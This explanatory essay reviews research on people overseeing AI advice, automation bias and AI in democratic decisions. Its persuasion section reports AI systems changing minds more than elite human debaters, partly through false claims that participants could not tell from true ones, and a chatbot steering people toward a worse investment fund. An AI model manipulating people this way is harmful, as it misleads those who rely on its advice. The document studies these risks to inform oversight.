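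*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions that tested knowledge, the reading of long documents and the ability to detect deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the people's answer on those questions and the model's on the rest would have scored 77.8%. Choosing between the answers based on the confidence that people and the model reported scored 69.3%. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help.

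In one experiment, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where the model was least sure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Almost all the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the help made no clear difference. Splitting the questions into smaller parts helped people with long documents but did not help them detect deception at all, the skill people would need to supervise an AI with hidden aims.

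People sometimes improve on AI advice that is already good. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and a person made the final choice. These teams did about 10% better than the language model without the person or the person without the language model, whichever did better.

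### The arithmetic of overruling an AI

The better the AI is, the harder it is for a supervisor to improve on it. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*. People overrule a share *w* of its correct answers by mistake, and replace a share *c* of its wrong answers with the right one. The team is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, and the people it advises correct its wrong answers at rate *c* and change its right answers to wrong ones at rate *w*. Their final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, which means that *c*/*w* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 70% of the time, people must correct its wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they change its right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be more than 9, and at 99%,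 more than 99.

Suppose the city's engineers review 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, of which 900 are right. They correct 40 of the 100 errors but also overrule 45 of the 900 correct forecasts. The city ends up with 895 correct forecasts, five fewer than if the engineers had changed nothing.

The engineers' review may still be worthwhile, because some forecasts matter more than others. If one of the 40 errors they corrected would have left a hospital without a flood barrier, and the 45 forecasts they spoiled concerned car parks, the review did far more good than harm. An experiment that only counts right answers does not measure this difference.

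### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

People reject or alter good advice because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount what a machine recommends even when it is right. People in the same office can also accept wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group had no help, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

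| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest. On the hardest questions, caseworkers scored 22% without help and 65% with a perfect chatbot, though they could have scored 100% by copying every suggestion. They presumably could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, and had no way of knowing that this chatbot was never wrong.

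Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were misled less often, but still misled sometimes. In a study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua, those with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than those with a deliberately flawed one. If a city replaces its flood model with a more accurate one, its engineers might therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

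Bad advice can also make people more confident. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When AI advice was available, the share of people who said they did not know an answer fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Offering people money for correct answers barely helped. Accuracy can hardly fall so far unless much of the advice is wrong, so these results do not apply to AI advice in general. They suggest, however, that a council may be least likely to ask for a second opinion when the advice it gets is bad.

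Experimental results on automation bias vary a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

### Officials who work with algorithms

Training might make officials less likely than members of the public to follow incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

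*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed earlier research on working officials and found that police officers followed incorrect advice even when their job was to supervise the algorithm and they were not required to obey it. American judges regularly departed from algorithmic advice, but usually in ways that made their decisions worse. The paper therefore warns that human discretion can add new inconsistency and bias instead of removing the algorithm's.

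*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of current AI with the Colorado officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why the job ended, an official has to write to them with further questions. The researchers built a system that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions, which the official can edit or delete. The trial used real past claims, and the state's quality reviewers graded questions from officials using the system, officials alone and the system alone.

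In the trial, officials who worked without AI did just as well as those who used it, and were just as quick. The officials liked the system, and the questions it helped to produce were much better than those in the historical files. But the officials without AI must also have outperformed those files, perhaps because they had more time than usual or knew that someone would grade their work. The AI may have made different officials' work more alike, which matters to claimants whose result depends on who reads their file.

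If the flood city's council buys an AI and then makes better plans, it could easily credit the AI for an improvement that may have come from the extra attention everybody paid to flood planning that year. This trial avoided that mistake. The trial is less informative about how councillors would use advice, because they have no existing rule for choosing a flood plan.

### AI as a persuader

Councillors and voters may also change what they want after talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

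The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
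|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI for eight hours, including what it would have said in their place. Their results then improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

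The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

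People also acted on what the AI told them. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This limits how much one conversation can change a voter's general outlook. But a council votes once on a sea wall, and if it votes the day after the conversation, it hardly matters that the effect on the councillors would have faded months later.

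The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A flood adviser shouldn't have such instructions, but its owner could add them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary investment funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. A chatbot that promoted the worse one reduced that share by almost 30 points. It was just as effective when people learned that it belonged to a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less influence. The city therefore can't rely on a notice naming the AI's maker. It could limit how much the AI may write and have someone check the claims before the councillors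 read them.

### Voting on a rule designed by AI

Unlike these experiments, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) involves a group that has to settle a conflict of interests. Four players received unequal amounts of money, and each decided how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule then determined how much each player got back. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player was tempted to keep her own money and share in what the others had paid.

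The players could reasonably disagree about the rule. Suppose one player has 10 coins and pays in 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and pay in both. The fund holds 11 coins and grows by 60% to 17.6.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of her own money paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

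No calculation shows which of these is fair, so the researchers trained an AI to find a rule that people would vote for. They recorded how people played, built simulated players that behaved and voted like them, and let the AI adjust its rule until it won as many simulated votes as possible. New human players then tried the AI's rule and one designed by people, and voted on which to keep.

The AI's rule won a majority. It compensated players who had started with less and gave very little to those who contributed only a small part of what they had, which resembles the last row of the table. The players kept the final say, and they voted after playing under both rules. Most voters can't test their options first, for example when a flood council has to choose between two sea walls.

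However, the AI's goal was to win votes, and a majority can vote for something unfair. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a politician wins by dividing a cake between two of three voters, and an AI that seeks votes has the same incentive. The AI found a fairly generous rule in this game, which is encouraging, but it might not do so in a game where three players could profit by taking everything from the fourth.

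### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues went further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) by giving groups no fixed list of rules to choose from. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons.

Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether the city should protect the poorer district before the harbour. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to select those most likely to win wide support. The members rate and criticise the selected drafts, the language model revises them, and the members choose again.

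In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions also moved closer together during the process. The AI's lead is modest, since two equally good mediators would each be preferred 50% of the time, but an AI can serve thousands of groups at once.

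Sætra, who defended a limited AI technocracy, criticizes this system in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. He accepts the statistics but doubts that the participants deliberated, since they dealt with a machine instead of each other. He thinks friction between people is useful because it shows them what their opponents care about. The researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other, so the machine may have produced wording that everyone could accept without addressing what they disagreed about. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

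The ratings are a doubtful measure of quality. Enríquez and colleagues support this kind of technology but point out that users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement and simple statements to subtle ones. Selecting drafts also gives the machine some control over the agenda, because members never see statements that the second model predicts they will dislike.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the machine "something genuinely new in the world" but argues that research of this kind leaves out most of politics. People form their opinions in parties, churches, unions and other lasting groups, and they compromise partly because they will have to deal with each other again. The essay gives the example of an American algorithm that decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients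 and donors' families. They took ten years to agree on how much weight to give factors such as age. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most could accept it, and they had become a community able to argue about the next version.

This is a strong objection to using AI to settle a dispute, but not to using it to start a discussion. Five residents may argue better after reading a fair summary of their disagreement. But it would be risky to assume that residents who approved a paragraph about a wall will accept the wall if it is built in the wrong place.

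### Accepting a decision after losing

Democracies depend on what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can strengthen this consent in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They also measured respect and understanding between participants, which Sætra found missing from the earlier work.

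The 181 participants, all in the United States, voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had previously talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a visual map of the people who had given interviews, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted each would support the proposal. They could click on a person to read about their life and hear them describe, in their own voice, an experience that shaped their view. Everyone then learned the outcome, which always went against them.

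Participants who saw the map but had no interview trusted the decisions more than those who had neither, by 0.71 standard deviations. They also said they better understood how the decisions were made, by 0.77 standard deviations. The effect on their willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and could be due to chance. Support for the policies hardly changed, so greater agreement with the outcome does not explain why people accepted it.

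The AI interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the map's effect on their trust by 0.53, to a gain of about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more involved and took defeat harder. If so, a city that consults its residents at length and then decides against them may lose some of the goodwill it hoped to gain.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose which people appeared on the map so that every decision would go against the participant. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. Some participants were suspicious. One thought the percentages might not be real, but decided they were after hearing a recording of their own voice on the map. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers' selection had created the majority. The experiment shows that such a map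 can increase perceived legitimacy even when the decision has no legitimate basis. A city that used one would need an independent body to check that the people shown matched its residents.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from AI. The comparison group saw only the result, and a short film of residents explaining their views might have worked as well. An AI can interview far more people than a film crew, but the experiment didn't test whether interviewing more people makes the losers more willing to accept a decision.

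### What happens after the first hour

All these people dealt with an AI only briefly. A persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants in the experiment on losers' consent knew that no law would change. Some people might take more care over a decision about their own street, but a councillor with forty other items on the agenda might take less, having less time for each than a participant who is paid to concentrate on one.

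More importantly, the experiments show little about how reliance on AI develops over time. In Oberman's model, reliance grows a little with each piece of advice, so almost none of it would appear in an hour-long experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their averages do not show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months, but they measured the effect of past conversations, not of regular contact with an adviser.

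*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) suggests how regular AI advice might affect people's own judgement. Participants estimated risks, making their own prediction before they saw an algorithm's. Those who received advice every time began to imitate it, so that even their first predictions resembled the algorithm's earlier ones. Those who received advice only when the system estimated that it would improve their prediction paid more attention to it, made more accurate final predictions and kept more of their own strengths. The imitation weakens the proposal that councillors should record their views before they open the AI's report, because earlier advice may already have shaped those views.

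A city could measure this change by planting errors. Each year, someone outside the engineering department would insert 20 known mistakes among the AI's forecasts, such as a pump with twice its real capacity, and remove them before the council saw the results. The share the engineers caught would give an estimate of *c* in the formula above, and their objections to correct forecasts would give an estimate of *w*. If they caught 14 of the 20 in the first year and only 5 in the sixth, the city would know before a real mistake got through that its engineers were losing the ability to check the AI.

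## Whom the public wants to decide

Residents might not want an AI, or anyone else, to choose a flood plan for them, even if the city's engineers caught every error in the AI's forecasts. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public views on AI, asked 1,103 people from 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. In the results, published in August 2026 as part of the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so. The remaining 38% chose none of these.

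Participants therefore seem to have objected more to giving up the decision than to AI itself. In several areas, they even preferred AI help to human help. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from people. But the question made deciding for oneself look easier than it is. If every resident of the flood city decides for herself which sea wall she wants, the city still has to settle on one, and a vote or an elected council will impose it on those who wanted another.

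Some forms of AI help were much more popular than others. While 77.2% of respondents said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household, they might not actually do so. Some 38.0% wanted AI to look for common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new rules on the common ground it found. About 31% would be comfortable with an AI writing their arguments, 27% with an AI presenting them and 10% with an AI attending a meeting in their place. CIP suspects that these attitudes may change, and warns that handing over more of the process to AI could become the default.

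### Better decisions without the right to decide

CIP also told participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than people. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that people should make the decisions because the decisions affect people and not the AI. Yet 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

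There is no contradiction here, because someone can expect the AI to pick a better flood plan than the council and still want to vote on it. About a third of the participants must have held some such combination of views, since 36.6% thought that AI could decide better and only 3.7% chose it to decide for them. The overlap with the 65.8% could be far smaller. Those two shares add up to 102.4%, so perhaps only 2.4% of participants said both that AI could outperform politicians and that it should never make the rules. (These figures are approximate, because the number of people who answered varied slightly between questions.)

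Elected representatives are also a low bar for comparison. Almost half of the participants said that one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would not change anything. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers earlier rounds, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only about 34% trusted the companies that make the chatbots, and an AI that made collective decisions would also come from a company.

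CIP recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were mostly urban and familiar with digital services, and 67% were under 35. CIP says that the results do not represent any country's population. Correcting for age might not change them much. If 40% of the younger participants and 30% of the older ones thought AI could outperform politicians, the figure for an electorate with 30% of its voters under 35 would be 33% instead of 37%. However, no such correction can add the opinions of people who never answer online surveys. People who work on AI and democracy also helped CIP shape the questions and the overall story, which contrasts "democratic surrender", an option few people would choose, with "democratic empowerment".

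### Politicians, citizens, experts and AI

CIP's main question did not mention experts. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) summarises several older surveys about government by experts. In 2008, most people in 19 of the 27 EU countries had a positive view of experts making political decisions, although national figures ranged from 20% to 90%. Support looks weaker when researchers ask for more detail. According to one later study, people want experts to design policies and carry them out but not to make the decisions. In another, covering nine European democracies, the share of people who fitted a strict definition of a technocrat ranged from 6.5% in Germany to 19% in Greece.

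Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, let people choose a combination of the three groups, whereas most researchers had assumed that people want one group to govern alone. In both of their studies, people wanted all three groups to have influence, but in unequal amounts, and the group they wanted to have the largest say was not always the same.

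Deciding how much influence each group should have doesn't settle who has the final say. Suppose a resident would give politicians 40% of the influence, citizens 35% and experts 25%. If the politicians want the harbour plan and the other two groups want to protect the poorer district, the politicians have the largest single share, but the others have 60% between them. She may never have considered whether the largest share or the combined majority should prevail.

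Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked about AI alongside politicians, citizens and human experts. People gave AI considerably less weight than any of those groups and preferred it to advise them. They thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. This is the most direct evidence that the public would rather have an expert committee decide than an AI. But people saw AI and experts as contributing to legitimacy in a similar way. Researchers often divide perceived legitimacy into input (whether people had a say), throughput (whether the process was fair) and output (whether the results are good), and people thought both AI and experts contributed more to output than to the other two.

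### The same budget from different deciders

An earlier experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), which König discusses, tested these three parts of legitimacy separately. In April 2019, 572 members of a German research panel read about how the European Union might divide its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, as they do now, another that an AI decided alone, and a third that an AI made proposals which politicians then passed. All three groups saw the same chart of spending by policy area. They rated the process and its results on scales from 1 to 5.

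| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians pass (compared with politicians alone) | AI decides alone (compared with politicians alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Whether it would achieve its goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Whether they accepted the budget | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

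The two researchers had expected AI to score better than politicians on results, but it scored worse. Everyone saw the same chart, so people who liked the budget less must have been reacting to who had made it. The politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on whether citizens had a say, and the score was even lower with the AI.

The panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, most of them with a university education, so these effects may be larger or smaller among Germans in general. The text did not explain what the AI would count as an "optimal" budget. Respondents may have been wary of an AI whose objectives they did not know, and a city that published how much weight it gave each objective might get a better reception.

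König's survey of 1,115 Germans covered six uses of AI, from routine administrative tasks to standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority rose. It was above the middle of the scale only for routine administrative tasks, and very low for AI that made decisions in place of politicians. About one respondent in ten was neutral or favourable towards that use.

König also wanted to know whether people's idea of democracy explained their answers. For AI in offices or as an adviser to politicians, it hardly did. What mattered there was whether people were optimistic about AI in general. For AI that replaces politicians, ideas of democracy did matter:

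- People who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were less favourable to AI.
- So were populists, in the sense of people who think politics should carry out the single true will of the people.
- People who thought that government should simply deliver whatever citizens currently want were more favourable.
- People who preferred to leave politics to professional politicians and not be bothered with it were also more favourable.

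People who wanted experts to govern were no more likely than others to want AI to do so. König suggests that supporters of expert government have human experts in mind. If so, a city cannot treat support for an expert committee as support for an AI, even though both are meant to base decisions on knowledge. Dissatisfaction with politics also made little difference, which counts against the idea that dissatisfied voters will turn to AI to replace politicians. But all the characteristics König measured explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians with AI.

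### AI in the British and Japanese parliaments

The two German studies took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public at the end of 2022. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked similar questions in November 2024, when many more people had used such a model. They asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan to rate two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

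| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots" taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI that makes the decisions, so familiarity had not made the idea popular. Almost half gave the lowest rating even to AI that only helps make them. This qualifies the earlier German result, in which people thought a budget proposed by an AI and passed by politicians was almost as legitimate as one from politicians alone. But the countries and questions differ, so the contrast does not show that people have become more opposed.

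It is also hard to reconcile with the popularity of AI help in CIP's survey. CIP's participants may have been imagining help for themselves. An AI that explains the five flood plans to a resident gives her more influence over the council, but one that advises the councillors may give her less. CIP's participants were also younger and more digital, which could also explain the difference, and nobody has yet asked the same people both questions.

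In both the UK and Japan, people who saw AI as beneficial or felt able to use it were more favourable, and people who feared it were less so. Women and older people tended to be more sceptical, though not on every question in the UK. British graduates liked AI helping parliament more than other people did, but after Pickering and colleagues accounted for general attitudes to AI, graduates were less willing than others to let it decide. People on the political right in the UK were more favourable to both uses, but political position made no clear difference in Japan.

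Pickering and colleagues' averages exclude everyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know", which removed a quarter of the British sample and nearly a fifth of the Japanese one. Many of those people might be undecided about AI in parliament, and a council that reads "four in five reject it" could overlook them.

### More trust and less control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in the UK about three specific tasks rather than about AI in the abstract. The tasks were processing taxes, approving welfare benefits, and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Each person read one short text about each task. Some texts described how officials do the work now, and others described how AI could do it and what the benefits would be. A third set listed the same benefits but added one of three warnings: that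 the state could become dependent on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's feeling that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.50. A resident can think that the government works better with AI and also feel that she has less say in it. This adds to the earlier studies, which mostly treated acceptance of AI as a single attitude.

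The warnings had a much larger effect. Each raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level among people who had read only about human officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that early gains in efficiency will lead governments to use more AI, and that the public will notice the loss of control only later.

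That is a prediction based on texts that people read in a few minutes. Citizens may never learn that an office has come to depend on its software, or they may get used to it. The experiment was also one-sided, since nobody read a warning that human officials can be slow, biased or hard to challenge. Such a warning might have lowered trust in them as well. All three tasks involved applying existing rules to individual cases, so the results do not show how people would react to an AI that chose a flood plan.

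Adding a human official does not necessarily reassure people. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which British respondents chose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits that differed in several features. Respondents generally preferred more human involvement, but for parking permits they preferred less when officials had a lot of discretion, perhaps because they feared favouritism. They found systems more acceptable when they were accurate and transparent, allowed appeals and did not involve private companies. Human involvement did little to compensate when a system lacked these features, so a city is unlikely to win people over to an inaccurate AI by having an official sign its decisions.

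### What the wording does to the answers

The best-known figures on this subject come from IE University in Spain. In its 2019 survey, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, about half favoured replacing members of parliament with AI, from around 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. The apparent doubling of support may partly reflect the wording of the 2021 question. As König points out, it asked whether people wanted to reduce the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an AI. People who only wanted fewer politicians, which is a popular option almost everywhere, could also say yes.

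| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How would you most like community decisions handled? (CIP) | 3.7% want an AI to decide for them |
| Could AI make better decisions for you than elected representatives? (CIP) | 36.6% agree |
| Should there be fewer members of parliament, with an AI in their seats? (IE University, 2021) | About half of Europeans agree |
| Do you support "AI or robots" taking decisions for politicians? (Pickering and colleagues, UK) | Nearly 80% do not support it at all |

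A newspaper could use these answers to report either that the public wants AI government or that it rejects it. Differences between samples explain some of the spread, but the first two answers come from the same survey. The first question offered AI as one of several options, while the second only asked people to rate its ability against that of politicians. In the last question, the word "robots" may have put some people off by making them imagine a physical machine as a minister.

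Mentioning AI can also change how people judge humans. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study that asked people how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, with either AI or human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, a professor at Exeter, explains that once people can imagine an AI making the decision, they may start to doubt that a human is always the best choice. A poll might therefore get a lower rating for the council if it asks residents about AI first.

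The flood city could avoid some of these problems by asking residents to choose between complete arrangements: a council advised by an AI, a committee of engineers advised by the same AI, and the AI alone, each with the same forecasts and the same right of appeal. Half the residents could see the options in reverse order. The city should also say which plan each arrangement would probably choose, but vary this at random, because otherwise harbour residents might back whichever decider they expect to build the harbour wall.

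### Why popularity does not settle who has the right

If the city ran this survey perfectly and 80% of residents wanted the AI to choose, the AI would have perceived legitimacy but might still lack the right to decide. People's opinions depend on what they have been told. In the British experiment, adding one paragraph turned a gain in trust into a loss. When Fulay and colleagues showed participants a map of opinions, trust in the decisions rose, even though the researchers had arranged the apparent majority.

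A survey cannot establish who has the right to decide, whether that right comes from good results or from a fair procedure. Residents may be wrong about how good the AI's plans are, and a questionnaire does not replace a debate and a binding vote. The typical respondent completed the survey by Wuttke and colleagues in six and a half minutes. The 20% who objected have to live behind the same wall as everyone else, and the AI's popularity gives them no reason to accept its right to demolish their street.

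An unpopular institution can also have a right to decide. A court that stops the council from taking houses without compensation may anger most of the city, because the wall will cost more, but that anger doesn't make its ruling illegitimate. Anyone who thinks the survey should settle the matter is assuming that the public should choose who decides, an assumption that other arguments may support but the survey can't.

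The city still has practical reasons to care what residents believe. If they think the AI has no right to choose, they may refuse to sell their houses or pay the flood levy, and the city will have to use more force or give up the plan. It should therefore ask people whether they object and why. If they object because they cannot appeal, the city can create an appeals process. But better software will not change the minds of people who object, as many of CIP's participants might, because the AI will not have to live behind the wall.

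## How governments use AI advice, and what the law reserves for people

The surveys found much more support for AI that advises than for AI that decides, and most governments that use AI officially limit it to advice. Albania, however, gave an AI the title of minister, and Kazakhstan gave one a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, which owns some of the country's largest companies. Such announcements describe what a government wants a system to do, which may differ from what the system does. The table shows the situation in late 2026, as far as official statements and news reports establish it.

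| System | Step of the decision | Who formally decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult (UK) | Sorting public comments | Ministers and parliament | In use |
| Law-making system (United Arab Emirates) | Drafting laws | The government | Approved in 2025, with a target for speed |
| Reports on government decisions (Ukraine) | Forecasting who gains and loses | Cabinet and parliament | In testing |
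| National AI System (United Arab Emirates) | Advising ministers | Ministers | Advisory member since January 2026 |
| Diella (Albania) | Awarding public contracts, according to the announcement | Officials, as far as is known | Has the title of minister, but its powers are unclear |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | Advising and voting on the fund's board | The board, which includes SKAI | Pilot |

### Sorting public comments

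In 2025, the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to a call for evidence. Officials sorted them into themes with Consult, an AI tool the British government built for this purpose. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking it. If that was their total working time, the experts had about 1.6 seconds per response and can't have read every one.

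Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the Consult tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one, but Consult still comes out ahead after correcting for this. If everyone gave each response a single theme, Consult could match just one group only where the groups disagreed, which was on 45% of responses. It must then have matched both groups on at least 38%, so on average it matched each group at least 60% of the time (38% plus half of 45%).

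A tool can miss a rare but important objection and still have a high rate of agreement, as Lazar and Manuali feared. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate, and that governments should disclose when they use such tools.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits the AI tool Consult with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The tool did not make that decision. The Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water* explains that the commission made recommendations to the British and Welsh governments, which then respond and consult on proposals. The government projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across the whole civil service, but that figure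 measures only the time saved reading comments, not whether the resulting policy is better.

The Independent Water Commission made some choices about whose opinions to count before any sorting began. Two campaign groups, 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, had run their own surveys. According to the commission's *Interim summary of responses*, it added the answers to its main analysis where the questions matched its own, which greatly increased the number of responses to some questions, and analysed the other answers separately. In the flood city, a harbour residents' association might send in 3,000 copies of the same letter. Whether officials count them as one opinion or 3,000 could matter more than how accurately an AI sorts them.

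AI also makes such letters easier to write. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that a British tool already helps people object to planning applications. He suggests allowing each citizen only one statement. This would stop one person from sending thousands of letters, but officials would have to verify everyone's identity, which might discourage people who prefer to complain anonymously.

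Parliaments also use such tools on their own members' proposals. The Italian Senate uses software to group similar amendments and flag those that may be meant to delay a vote. This lets staff compare amendments faster, but a senator whose serious amendment resembles many frivolous ones has reason to ask how the software classified it.

### Drafting the law

Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that a British act of parliament already contains text from a language model. His sources are unnamed officials who work on the government's use of AI, so the claim is hard to check. When they read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI, they joked that Britain had done it first, but decided not to make the British use public.

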